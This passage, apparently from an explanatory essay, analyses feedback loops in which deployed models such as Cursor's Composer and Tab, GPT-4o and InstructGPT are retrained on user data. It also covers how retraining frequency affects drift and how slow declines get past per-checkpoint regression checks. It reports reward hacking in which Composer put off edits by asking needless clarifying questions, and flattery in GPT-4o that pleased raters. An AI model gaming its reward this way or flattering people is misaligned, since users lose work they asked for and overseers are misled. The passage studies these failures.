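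The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized additional ones, and the rate of edits would have kept falling if Cursor had not noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor had deliberately made silence worth zero in its Tab model, and broken calls and needless questions accidentally had the same advantage in Composer.

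Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. That holds only for failures that affect the reward or that someone monitors. The needless questions did not lower the reward and, at first, did not harm users enough to stop the trend. Flattery in GPT-4o pleased the people who rated it.

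Data from such loops can also be used to train other models. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* describes a July 2026 model that the company trained jointly with SpaceXAI. The training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how people work with code and software tools. The training data therefore depend on whichever models those people were using, as well as on earlier versions of Grok.

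### What shorter rounds change

The cases differ in where the released model enters the next round's data.

| Case | What users supply | Length of a round | Channel documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Prompts | Months | Prompts |
| Meta AI | Prompts and hearts | One live test | Ratings as a reward; no measured shift in prompts |
| GPT-4o | Ratings and return visits | Two to three months | Retention, and ratings as a reward |
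| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Prompts, through the code |
| Composer | Kept edits and complaints | About 5 hours | Prompts, through the code and the data filter |

None of them documents rating feedback in the strict sense. Hearts, thumbs and accepted suggestions show what people liked, not whether their standards moved.

Shorter rounds keep the training data up to date. A company that retrains every five hours can follow a surge of tax questions before a filing deadline, while one that retrains monthly may train on the surge after it has ended. Shorter rounds can also stop a loop from overshooting. In the earlier example of brief and detailed answers, if people react against the model (s = −1.5) and complete 90 per cent of their adjustment in a month, monthly retraining makes the split swing past even each round and end up a quarter further from it than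 before. With retraining every five hours, the distance from even halves in less than four days.

Retraining more often does not stop a runaway loop, because the threshold stays at s = 1. In the earlier case of slow responses, s was 1.5, people completed a tenth of their adjustment each month, and monthly retraining increased the distance from the even split by 5 per cent a month. If people adjust at the same pace but the company retrains every five hours, it releases 146 versions a month. Each version increases the distance by only 0.036 per cent, but together they increase it by 5.4 per cent a month, slightly faster than with monthly retraining.

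Frequent releases also make slow changes harder to see. Cursor checks each Composer checkpoint for significant regressions. If a company compared each checkpoint only with the one before, a decline of 0.1 per cent would probably pass, and 146 such declines in a month would add up to about 14 per cent. Comparing with a checkpoint from a month earlier would reveal the decline, provided the test still includes the kinds of task the model has got worse at.
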